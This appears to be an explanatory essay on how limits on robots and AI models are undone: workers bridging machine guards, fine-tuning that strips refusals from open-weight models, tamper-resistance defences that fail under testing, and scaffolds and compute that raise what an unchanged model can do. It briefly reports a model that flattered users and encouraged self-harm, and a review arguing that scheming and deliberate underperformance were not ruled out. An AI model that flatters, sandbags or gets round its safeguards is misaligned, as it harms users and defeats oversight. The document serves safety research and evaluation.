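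They also asked 50 specialists from universities and industry about their robots, and 20 answered. About 30% found the default safety measures too limiting for some jobs, and 60% had customized them. More than half did not consider a cyber attack a realistic threat, and 76% had never had a professional security assessment. The survey is very small, and some respondents must have skipped questions, since 76% of 20 is not a whole number. Customizing a safety measure also doesn't necessarily defeat it. A factory may have good reason to redraw a boundary for a new job, and the new limits may be stricter in places. But the survey suggests that many people responsible for robots want to adjust the robots' limits, which is a more ordinary reason for a limit to change than an attack.

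### Guards that people defeat

Owners of machines with purely physical safeguards also want to adjust them, and many do. A guard door on a machine usually has a switch that cuts the power when the door opens, and a worker can defeat it by bridging the switch, for instance with a piece of wire, or by removing the guard. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), published by the German accident insurers, surveyed about 1,000 workplace safety experts and used a more detailed questionnaire to study about 200 machines. The experts estimated that people had tampered with at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, permanently or temporarily, according to DGUV, the insurers' association.

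KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from the German commission that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, gives the same 37% as a share of protective devices, not machines. These are different claims, because one machine can have several such devices. In both versions, the number is an expert estimate rather than a count of bridged switches in German factories.

The insurers' research institute ran a second survey, of 840 safety specialists, between the end of 2019 and the summer of 2022. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that, by the specialists' account, people tamper with more than a quarter of all machines, some of them permanently, and that this causes about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. The two surveys are not reliable evidence of a decline from 37% to something over 25%, because they asked different people and may not have asked the same question. The safer reading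 is that tampering was common in 2006 and still common sixteen years later.

KAN found tampering on recent machines as well as old ones, and traced much of it to jobs for which the designer had provided no safe method, such as setting up, adjusting and troubleshooting. A fitter who has to watch a cutting tool move in order to align it can't do so if opening the door stops the tool. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, likewise attributes most tampering to a protective concept that doesn't suit how people operate the machine, so they come to see the safeguard as harassment. Managers mostly tolerate tampering. The 2022 survey found a statistically significant link between that tolerance and accidents, and two-thirds of the specialists thought a clear commitment from management would be particularly effective against tampering.

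This is serious evidence against any simple claim that hardware limits are more durable than software limits. Bridging a safety switch with a piece of wire takes less work than finding a flaw in a robot controller, and it requires no knowledge of computer security. A steel guard works only as long as the people around it are willing to leave it in place. The German figures also weaken the argument that software limits are easier to undo because a bypass can be copied. A bridged switch can't be downloaded, yet a large share of the country's machines may have one, because thousands of workers faced the same nuisance and each spent a few minutes getting around it.

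Hardware and software limits still differ in how far one act of tampering reaches. A worker who bypasses a press's safeguard with a wire has to be in the factory, and the wire affects only that press. A flaw in a controller may expose every factory that uses the same model of controller, including those whose staff have never tampered with a safeguard.

Altering the hardware also leaves visible evidence. A missing guard is obvious from across the room, and an inspector who opens the cabinet can find the wire, while the alarms Leveson described gave no sign that someone had switched them off. Well-designed software can log every change, which may be better evidence than a wire that the worker removes before the inspector arrives. But in the German factories, visible evidence often did little good because the managers who could see it didn't mind.

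The surveys also counted only protective devices that somebody had added to a dangerous machine. These devices usually depend on a switch or a few bolts, whereas a machine limited by a weak motor and a light frame has no switch to bypass.

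## Undoing safeguards by changing a model's weights

The factory workers had to bridge safety switches one machine at a time, but someone who removes a safeguard from an open-weight model can share the altered file with anyone. How they remove it depends on whether the safeguard deleted a dangerous ability or only trained the model to refuse requests to use it.

### Why a refusal leaves the ability in place

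Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples that pair such requests with refusals. They often have people rate the model's answers and train it further to give more answers like the highly rated ones.

Both methods score only the model's outputs. A model that lacks the knowledge to make a poison gets the same score as one that has it but refuses, so training does not reward removing the knowledge. Teaching a model to refuse a certain kind of request also probably takes a much smaller change to its weights than removing a body of chemical knowledge.

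*The Alignment Veto* (2025) offers evidence of this from a harmless subject, questions about culture. It compares versions of one model, OLMo-32B, from successive stages of training. Later versions refused sensitive questions more often, but the answers they did give were more accurate. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model may have refused the questions it would have got wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, adds that such findings come from selected models and do not establish that safety training as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

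Undoing a refusal by further fine-tuning takes few examples, because the examples don't have to teach the model any chemistry. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), attackers have consistently undone the best safety fine-tuning within dozens of steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. Filters that run alongside an open-weight model are even easier to remove, because the user can choose not to run them.

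People also remove refusals by accident. A company might fine-tune a model on its own harmless documents and find that the model now answers requests it used to refuse. Tse and colleagues report this effect with common, benign datasets.

### Trying to delete the ability afterwards

If the trouble is that the knowledge is still there, the obvious remedy is to take it out. Unlearning methods try to do this to a finished model. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines the ideal result as a model that nobody could tell apart from one retrained from scratch without the unwanted material. Such retraining is expensive, so practical methods approximate it. They adjust the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

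forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the material it is meant to forget. The retain loss is low when the model still does well on everything else, and λ sets how much weight the retain loss gets. Some methods lower the forget loss by scrambling the model's internal activity whenever it processes hazardous text.

A forget loss trains a model to do badly on a subject, but the model can do badly without having lost the knowledge. Fine-tuning the model on something unrelated can test this. If the forgotten knowledge comes back, it must have been in the weights all along, because the new examples didn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models recovering forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that did not include it.

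### Rehearsing the attack

A method called TAR tries to make a safeguard survive further training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start by applying an ordinary unlearning method. They then run many rounds of simulated attack. In each round they work out what the weights would become if an attacker fine-tuned the model for a short while, and measure how well the attacked model handles hazardous text. They adjust the original weights so that the same attack would leave the model guessing. In outline, the training minimises

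*a* × (attacker's success after a simulated attack) + *b* × (damage to ordinary abilities)

where *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims. The first term is the new idea. Ordinary safety training scores the model as the developer releases it, while TAR scores the model as an attacker would leave it.

They tested TAR on a model with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge close to bioweapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Each question had four options, so guessing scores 25%. In biosecurity they tried 26 fine-tuning attacks, with these results:

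| Version of the model | General knowledge | Biosecurity questions before attack | Biosecurity questions after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Unlearning (RMU method) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Unlearning (LLMU method) | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Both unlearning methods looked successful until someone attacked them. TAR did far better, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects. It also worked less well for refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model.

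The average of 35.2% also makes TAR look more robust than it would be against an attacker, who needs only one method that works and wouldn't choose at random from the 26 attacks. Four of the 26 brought the biosecurity score back to 60% or more. Tamirisa and colleagues show these failures in a chart and say that TAR's robustness varies with the type of attack.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested an earlier release of TAR and a related defence called RepNoise, using only the kind of attack that each was claimed to withstand. The simplest test repeated some of the original attacks five times each, with random variation between runs. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three such attacks on TAR failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the retest, the best run of each of the three reached more than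 60% on the biosecurity questions. RepNoise failed in the same way. The original results fell within the range found in the retest, so they had not been misreported, but the first tests had given the attacker too few tries.

On the first released version of TAR, accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format, without changing the weights. A corrected version closed that gap but often produced gibberish in reply to questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, against 74.4% for the undefended model. It also complied with 32% of one set of general harmful requests, against 22% for the undefended model, so a safeguard against one hazard had apparently weakened the model's ordinary refusals.

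Most damagingly, both defences largely failed when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated, harmless material. Neither had removed the knowledge, according to the test described above. TAR seems to have worked partly by disrupting the early stage of an attacker's training, and a patient attacker can get past that.

The approach was new in 2024, so it would be unfair to treat these results as final. Qi and colleagues describe both defences as early progress and say they may still make attacks harder in some cases. But later evidence is not much more favourable. A review by Casper and colleagues found that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples, while the best result that outside testers have confirmed is only several hundred steps. The review's co-authors include researchers who worked on TAR and RepNoise, so the criticism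 doesn't come only from rivals.

Part of the gap comes from who does the testing, since people who build a defence know which attacks they designed it for, and outsiders have no reason to stop at those. There may also be theoretical limits on how well defences can work. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents impossibility results that may narrow the range of workable defences, and points to cryptography and changes to a model's architecture as more promising. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that removing information about a harmful task doesn't by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to learn it. Domenic Rosati led both that work and RepNoise.

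### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Until recently, nobody could compare these defences properly, because each group chose its own attacks and measure of success. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of them were versions of one Llama model, each already hardened against misuse by other researchers, one with TAR.

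The test covers nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Two fine-tune it on harmless data, to represent a user who damages the safeguards by accident. The ninth changes the model's internal activity while it runs, not its weights. For each model and attack, an automated search made 40 attempts with different settings, much as a persistent attacker would.

Hossain and colleagues scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Answers score higher if they comply and are specific and convincing. The researchers kept only attempts in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. This condition matters because crude tampering can produce a model that complies with harmful requests but may be too damaged to help a criminal. When one search maximized harmfulness without the condition, the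 model's general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.

Even under that condition, every one of the 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so an attacker doesn't need to know which is best. Interfering with a running model did less harm than these attacks in models of 7 to 8 billion weights, and harmless fine-tuning also raised scores less.

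In a further experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models, and none held up against the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of them cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores from around 0.4 to under 0.1, and attacks still produced average harmfulness of 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness under deliberate attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of the three models and had no effect on the other two. The ready-made TAR model among the original 21 did somewhat better, with worst-case harmfulness 0.12 below the undefended model's. But it scored only 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

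In the abstract of the February 2026 version of *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) singled out a method called Triplet as a leading defence, but in the version for an August conference they conclude that current defences largely fail.

StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is compliant, specific and convincing. A convincing recipe may still be wrong, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that 74% of the advice would work. The test also covers only refusals, so it shows little about models that never learned the dangerous material. The 21 models have at most 8 billion weights, while Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, says it has released one with a trillion. Preliminary runs on two larger models give no reason to expect that safeguards are harder to remove from larger models. A model with 32 billion weights scored 0.88, and one with 70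 billion scored 0.93.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not reverse that release, because every downloaded copy would keep working.

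Withdrawing an open-weight model is less effective than recalling a dangerous product. When a car maker recalls a faulty brake, some owners ignore the letter, but the number of faulty cars stops growing. After a developer withdraws a model, people who already have the weights can still copy and share them.

A user who wants a model without refusals doesn't need to know how to fine-tune one, because someone else has probably already done it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Websites that host models can delete these modified models, but they struggle to identify them reliably, and deleting a file doesn't remove copies people have already saved.

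Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards whether or not its weights are public. Many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have removed safeguards this way from GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as from the open-weight Llama 2. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) therefore argues that restricting open release doesn't address the source of the weakness, but it leaves out that open weights can be copied. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model doesn't normally receive a file, so the altered version stays on the company's computers, where the company can switch it off.

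Qi and colleagues could retest TAR and RepNoise and expose their weaknesses because the developers had published the defended models. A similar safeguard that a company kept private could fail in the same way without outsiders finding out.

### Is it worth raising the cost?

Defenders of tamper resistance can reply that safeguards, like locks, can be useful without being unbreakable. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and say that in practice developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe will hold off an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

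Making safeguards more expensive to remove from a downloadable model helps only until somebody pays to remove them and shares the result. A safe that takes fifteen minutes to crack gives a guard time to arrive, and the burglar needs another fifteen minutes for the next safe. Someone attacking a downloaded model can work at home without interruption and has to succeed only once, because the result can be copied. Suppose a defence raises the price of removal from $20 to $2,000 (both figures are invented). This would put off many people acting alone. But if one person pays and shares the result with 1,000 others, the cost averages about $2 each, and it keeps falling as the file spreads.

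Current defences don't seem to raise the cost of removing safeguards anywhere near that much. Even if a model resists thousands of training steps, removing its safeguards might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. They leave open whether finding suitable training data might be a more serious obstacle. It could be for specialised knowledge that few people have, and anyone planning a serious crime might not want to draw attention by sharing the modified model. The argument from copying is therefore weaker for narrow, dangerous expertise than for general refusals, which many people find annoying and some will remove as a hobby.

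The expense of running the largest models is a more lasting obstacle, because everyone who receives an altered file still needs computers powerful enough to run it. But the safeguard adds little to that expense.

The case for tamper resistance is stronger against accidents than against deliberate attacks. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records isn't trying to remove the refusals and won't try again if they survive. Hossain and colleagues tested two defences against a much weaker attack, which used a short run of training and only a small share of harmful data. One defence, tuned for this attack, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. The other, TAR, cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on a third. Against the full-strength attack, neither defence got harmfulness below 0.82 on any of the models. A developer could reasonably use such a method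 to protect customers from their own mistakes, provided the model stayed useful, but selling it as protection against criminals would be misleading.

A rating like the one for safes would make that difference clear, because the developer would have to state what kind of attacker the safeguard was tested against and for how long. Developers rarely publish this information. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against deliberate harmful fine-tuning before release.

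## Raising what an unchanged model can do with tools, scaffolds and better elicitation

Fine-tuning away a refusal requires a copy of the weights or a service that will adjust them. But even a customer who can only send text to a hosted model can often get more out of it without changing its weights. This usually overcomes an apparent inability, where the model fails at a task in one setup but succeeds in another.

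A model's weights determine how it turns a given input into an output, but not what someone puts into the input, how often they run the model or what they do with the results. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. A scaffold can add to that input too. So the same weights can perform quite differently depending on the software around them and how much someone spends on running them.

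### Four ways to get more from the same weights

A model can write a program but can't run it. With tools, the model outputs a request in an agreed format, the scaffold runs the program, and the result goes into the model's next input, so the model can respond to an error message or try something else. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured the effect on machine-learning competitions, where the task is to build a program that makes predictions from data. In one version, the model received a description of the data and had to write the whole program as text, seeing an error message only if the program crashed. In the other, it could open files, run code and debug as it went. The time limit was six hours in both. Direct access to the computer made a larger difference than anything else the researchers tried, and both weaker and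 stronger models gained from it.

A model retains nothing between runs, so it needs a scaffold to give it memory. Anything it should remember has to be in the input again, and the input has a maximum length, so the scaffold must choose what to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a case in which a scaffold dropped the wrong things. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly at them. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,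 and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

Repeated attempts help when successes are rare but easy to recognise. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 64% for 20 attempts and 92% for 50. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it again. Someone also has to pick out the success, which is easy when breaking into a computer, because the break-in either works or it doesn't, but hard when choosing among fifty plausible recipes without a laboratory. When Brilliantov's group had a model make independent attempts and submit the one that did best on its own checks, it finished 6.8 percentile points lower on the human leaderboard than if it had always picked its best attempt.

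McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on a larger scale in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They allowed models up to 999 submissions per task, sometimes telling them whether each answer was right. Repeated submission helped on all five of the standard tests they studied this way. This feedback mattered most for difficult academic questions and software repairs.

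The last method is to let the model work for longer. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may fail at a hard problem if it has to answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps lets it build on them, and with tools it can also explore, make mistakes and recover. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of a set of hacking tasks only after the testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the last.

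AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of larger token budgets in human working time. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Extra work helps less where a model can't check its answers. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

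### The compute-equivalent gain

A calculator helps with arithmetic and a better memory helps with long games, so it is hard to say which is the bigger improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the training computation to get the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps:

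1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with computation *C*.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score *p\**.
3. Estimate the computation *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

In one of their cases, researchers fine-tuned a copy of a GPT-3 model with about 6 billion weights to judge whether a proposed solution to a mathematical word problem was correct. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the judge chose the most promising. Together they outperformed a GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights that researchers had fine-tuned to answer directly. All the GPT-3 models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their training computation was proportional to their size, and the large model had taken about 26 times as much as the small one. Since the small model and its judge did better, *C′*/*C* is more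 than 26.

Training the judge took little computation. It was trained on 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems. At about 200 tokens a solution, that is 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the original 300 billion. But every answer then took about 200 times as much computation, because the system had to write 100 solutions and rate them all. This would be a serious expense for a company with millions of customers but hardly matters to someone who needs one answer.

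Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen methods in this way. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning, where a method needed it, typically cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimated that the computing for GPT-4's training cost around $50 million, of which 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000.

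These figures are dated, and they were rough even in 2023. Davidson's group ran no experiments and relied on published results, which may have come from tests that favoured the methods. In the original data, prompting a model to reason step by step improved its results on some mathematics tests as much as using about 9 times the training computation, but the gain was much smaller in data from later models. Several of the methods also involve fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Training computation can't measure an enhancement that allows something no bare model can do, such as browsing the web, because no amount of it would be equivalent. The survey is weaker evidence for the size of any one improvement than for how common cheap improvements were, and a regulator who monitored only large training runs would have missed all of them.

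### One model, two harnesses

More recent evidence comes from ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3 and had less reason than OpenAI to want high scores. In September 2026, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the same new model on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, the Provider Adapter. The score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number people need.

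The standard harness supplies all the information required to solve each game and lets the model carry notes forward, but the model has to choose what to write down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compact long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

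| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest with the standard harness. Using the adapter was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort, the full test cost about $17,300 with the adapter and $26,100 without it.

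Astra could do much better than 62.7%, and getting past that apparent limit would have saved money. The adapter didn't supply the games' rules or solutions, so Astra must already have been able to work them out. But the harness doesn't fully explain Astra's higher score. The older GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, although OpenAI tested it on a different set of games.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also doesn't measure progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize also cautions that its games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world, and says it isn't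 claiming Astra has general intelligence.

ARC Prize will keep publishing both scores. The standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapter score matters more for judging a capability limit, because someone trying to get past the limit has no reason to choose the weaker harness.

### What a failed test can prove

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, provided the model hasn't seen the answers, because a failure shows only that one setup, with one budget, didn't work. For example, *The Last Ones* is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have seen every model fail. Anthropic's Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million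 tokens, where AISI stopped the test.

A low success rate can also look more reassuring than it should. Irregular, which worked with AISI on the hacking tests, suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. Many people could afford that, so the low success rate raises the price of the task but doesn't mean the model can't do it.

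This is a problem for developers who want to show that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. They often present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes one kind, the inability argument, in which the developer shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities even without its safeguards. This argument depends on thorough elicitation.

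In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes that testers put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, including fine-tuning, better prompts and more computation, and that they also test a version of the model without safeguards that suppress its abilities. But there is always another way to improve a model's performance, and Google DeepMind leaves open how much effort is enough.

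Davidson's group suggests that developers allow for methods nobody has found yet by adding protections at a level of ability below the one they consider dangerous. Their example is Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and treated a danger threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. This safety buffer may need to be large. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets and is working on ways to check whether larger budgets still let a model complete harder tasks.

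Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that one of its models lacked the awareness and stealth needed for scheming, which means secretly working against its developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents a counter-case from outside reviewers, who objected that Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out deliberate underperformance and that its awareness tests were narrow. They also argued, from experience in safety-critical industries, that behavioural tests of a system whose workings nobody can inspect can't by themselves justify a high-stakes decision.

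Testers can rate a robot as Class I because its motor and gears have a maximum output, but nobody knows how to elicit a language model's full capability.

The buffer also has to last longer for a downloadable model than for a hosted one, because it must cover any technique people invent for as long as copies exist, including scaffolds that supply documents on subjects the developer left out of training.

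### Where better scaffolds add little

However, there is good evidence that elaborate scaffolds often add nothing. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a research group that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, compared its general-purpose scaffolds with ones that AI companies had optimised for their own models. It resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

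METR notes that companies built these products for people who check in on the work, whereas its own tests run unattended. The simple scaffolds also already had tools and could act repeatedly. The result is evidence that more elaborate prompts and planning add little to such a scaffold, but it doesn't show how much worse a model does without one.

Brilliantov's group reached a similar conclusion from the machine-learning competitions. They compared four elaborate published systems with a single long session of a plain coding agent, using the same models, hardware and time. With every frontier model they tested, the plain agent matched or beat the elaborate systems. An elaborate system did better only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and there the margins of error overlapped. Some additions made results worse. When three agents worked in parallel and could message one another, the share of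 results good enough for a competition medal fell from 55.7% to 33.3%.

A likely reason is that developers now train models to use tools, so strong models can do what a scaffold used to do for them. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with moving guards, it first wrote a route-finder and later added a program that modelled the patrols.

Some evidence doesn't fit this trend. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points on the harder tasks but GPT-5.5's by only 6, and more capable models weren't reliably less sensitive. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also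 had different tools, so Starace can't attribute the whole gap to how the scaffolds organised the work. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve other models by further training, companies' own scaffolds beat a generic one on the same model in every case except Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 17.1% with its own and 17.3% with the generic one. Most of those comparisons rest on single runs.

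Small changes can help even strong models. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction to make the agent stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then reminded it of the goal and told it to continue. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. The agent also used more computation, which may account for some of the gain. Rodionov then let the script, rather than the model, restart a game after a loss. This closed about a third to three-fifths of the remaining gap between the agent and a scaffold designed for these games, although the model already had the information to restart them itself.

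These studies suggest that tools and memory help a great deal, while elaborate organisation on top of them often adds little with strong models. If a plain scaffold is nearly as good as an elaborate one, getting the most out of a strong model takes less skill than it used to, which is a problem for anyone relying on a model's apparent inability. Money may now matter more. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate the newest models' abilities the most. METR's result shows that this doesn't hold for every kind of task.

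### A new tool on a robot's wrist

Tools can get around physical limits too, because the limits on a robot arm don't apply to whatever someone attaches to it. Some tools, such as a spike or a long rod, only redistribute what the arm already supplies. A rod that doubles the distance from the joint to the tip doubles the tip's speed but halves its force.

Other tools supply their own energy. Suppose someone fits a Class I arm with a small battery-powered grinder, whose disc weighs 100 g, measures 12.5 cm across and spins at 11,000 turns a minute. The disc holds about 130 J, more than 400 times the 0.31 J that the arm's moving parts can carry at the class limits, and its rim moves at 72 m/s. The arm's weak motor and slow gears still work as designed, but they no longer limit the energy that can cause harm.

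Some of the tools people give AI systems are software, and others are physical. Better memory helps a model use abilities it already has, while laboratory equipment lets it do things it couldn't do by producing text alone. Davidson's group describes a 2023 system in which copies of GPT-4 searched the web, planned chemical experiments and sent instructions to a liquid-handling robot to make several substances. Each new user of such a system needs a robot and chemicals, whereas a scaffold that only runs code or manages memory costs almost nothing to copy.

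## Limits that the provider can change or that a new model replaces

A customer can build any scaffold around a hosted model, but the model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can impose limits that the customer cannot remove. Most of these limits are settings, which the provider can change for one customer or for everyone without changing anything outside its own data centres.

### The layers around a hosted model

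The model's tendency to refuse some requests is part of its weights. The provider usually adds a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the customer's message. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers, and the customer's account determines which model the customer can use and how strict the screening is.

A model's written instructions alone can greatly change how often it gives harmful answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the model's answers to harmful requests in seven languages. With no system prompt, 94.67% of the answers were harmless. On Anthropic's consumer site, with a nearly final version of the site's prompt, 99.53% were. Failures fell from about one request in 19 to about one in 200 with the same weights. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use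 but still gave too much detail. Even so, an employee could raise or lower the failure rate by editing the prompt.

The classifiers for cyberattacks work in two stages. A probe, which measures activity inside the network as it processes text, screens all traffic and flags anything that seems related to hacking. A second language model, trained on examples of forbidden exchanges, then checks the flagged traffic, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's products, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

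Anthropic has to choose how suspicious a request must be before the system blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", which blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. This mostly affects innocent customers. Suppose one in 1,000 requests is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the rest (all three figures are invented). Out of a million requests, it would block 990 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about ten in eleven blocks would be mistakes. A wider margin would block even more harmless requests. The provider will therefore keep hearing complaints, nearly all of them justified, from people who want it to block less.

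### One model sold with two sets of safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted organisations that work in cybersecurity or the life sciences.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, on an old version of Firefox. The model received a set of known crashes and had to turn one into a program that could read and copy a secret file. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, against 131 for Opus 5, one of Anthropic's general-purpose models. The test used the browser's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer layers of protection, so a success there would not be enough to break into an ordinary user's computer. Anthropic didn't publish a result for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers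 fire throughout such tests and Opus 4.8 does the work. Fable 5.1 therefore seems to the public to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8. That is true of the product, but its weights are more capable.

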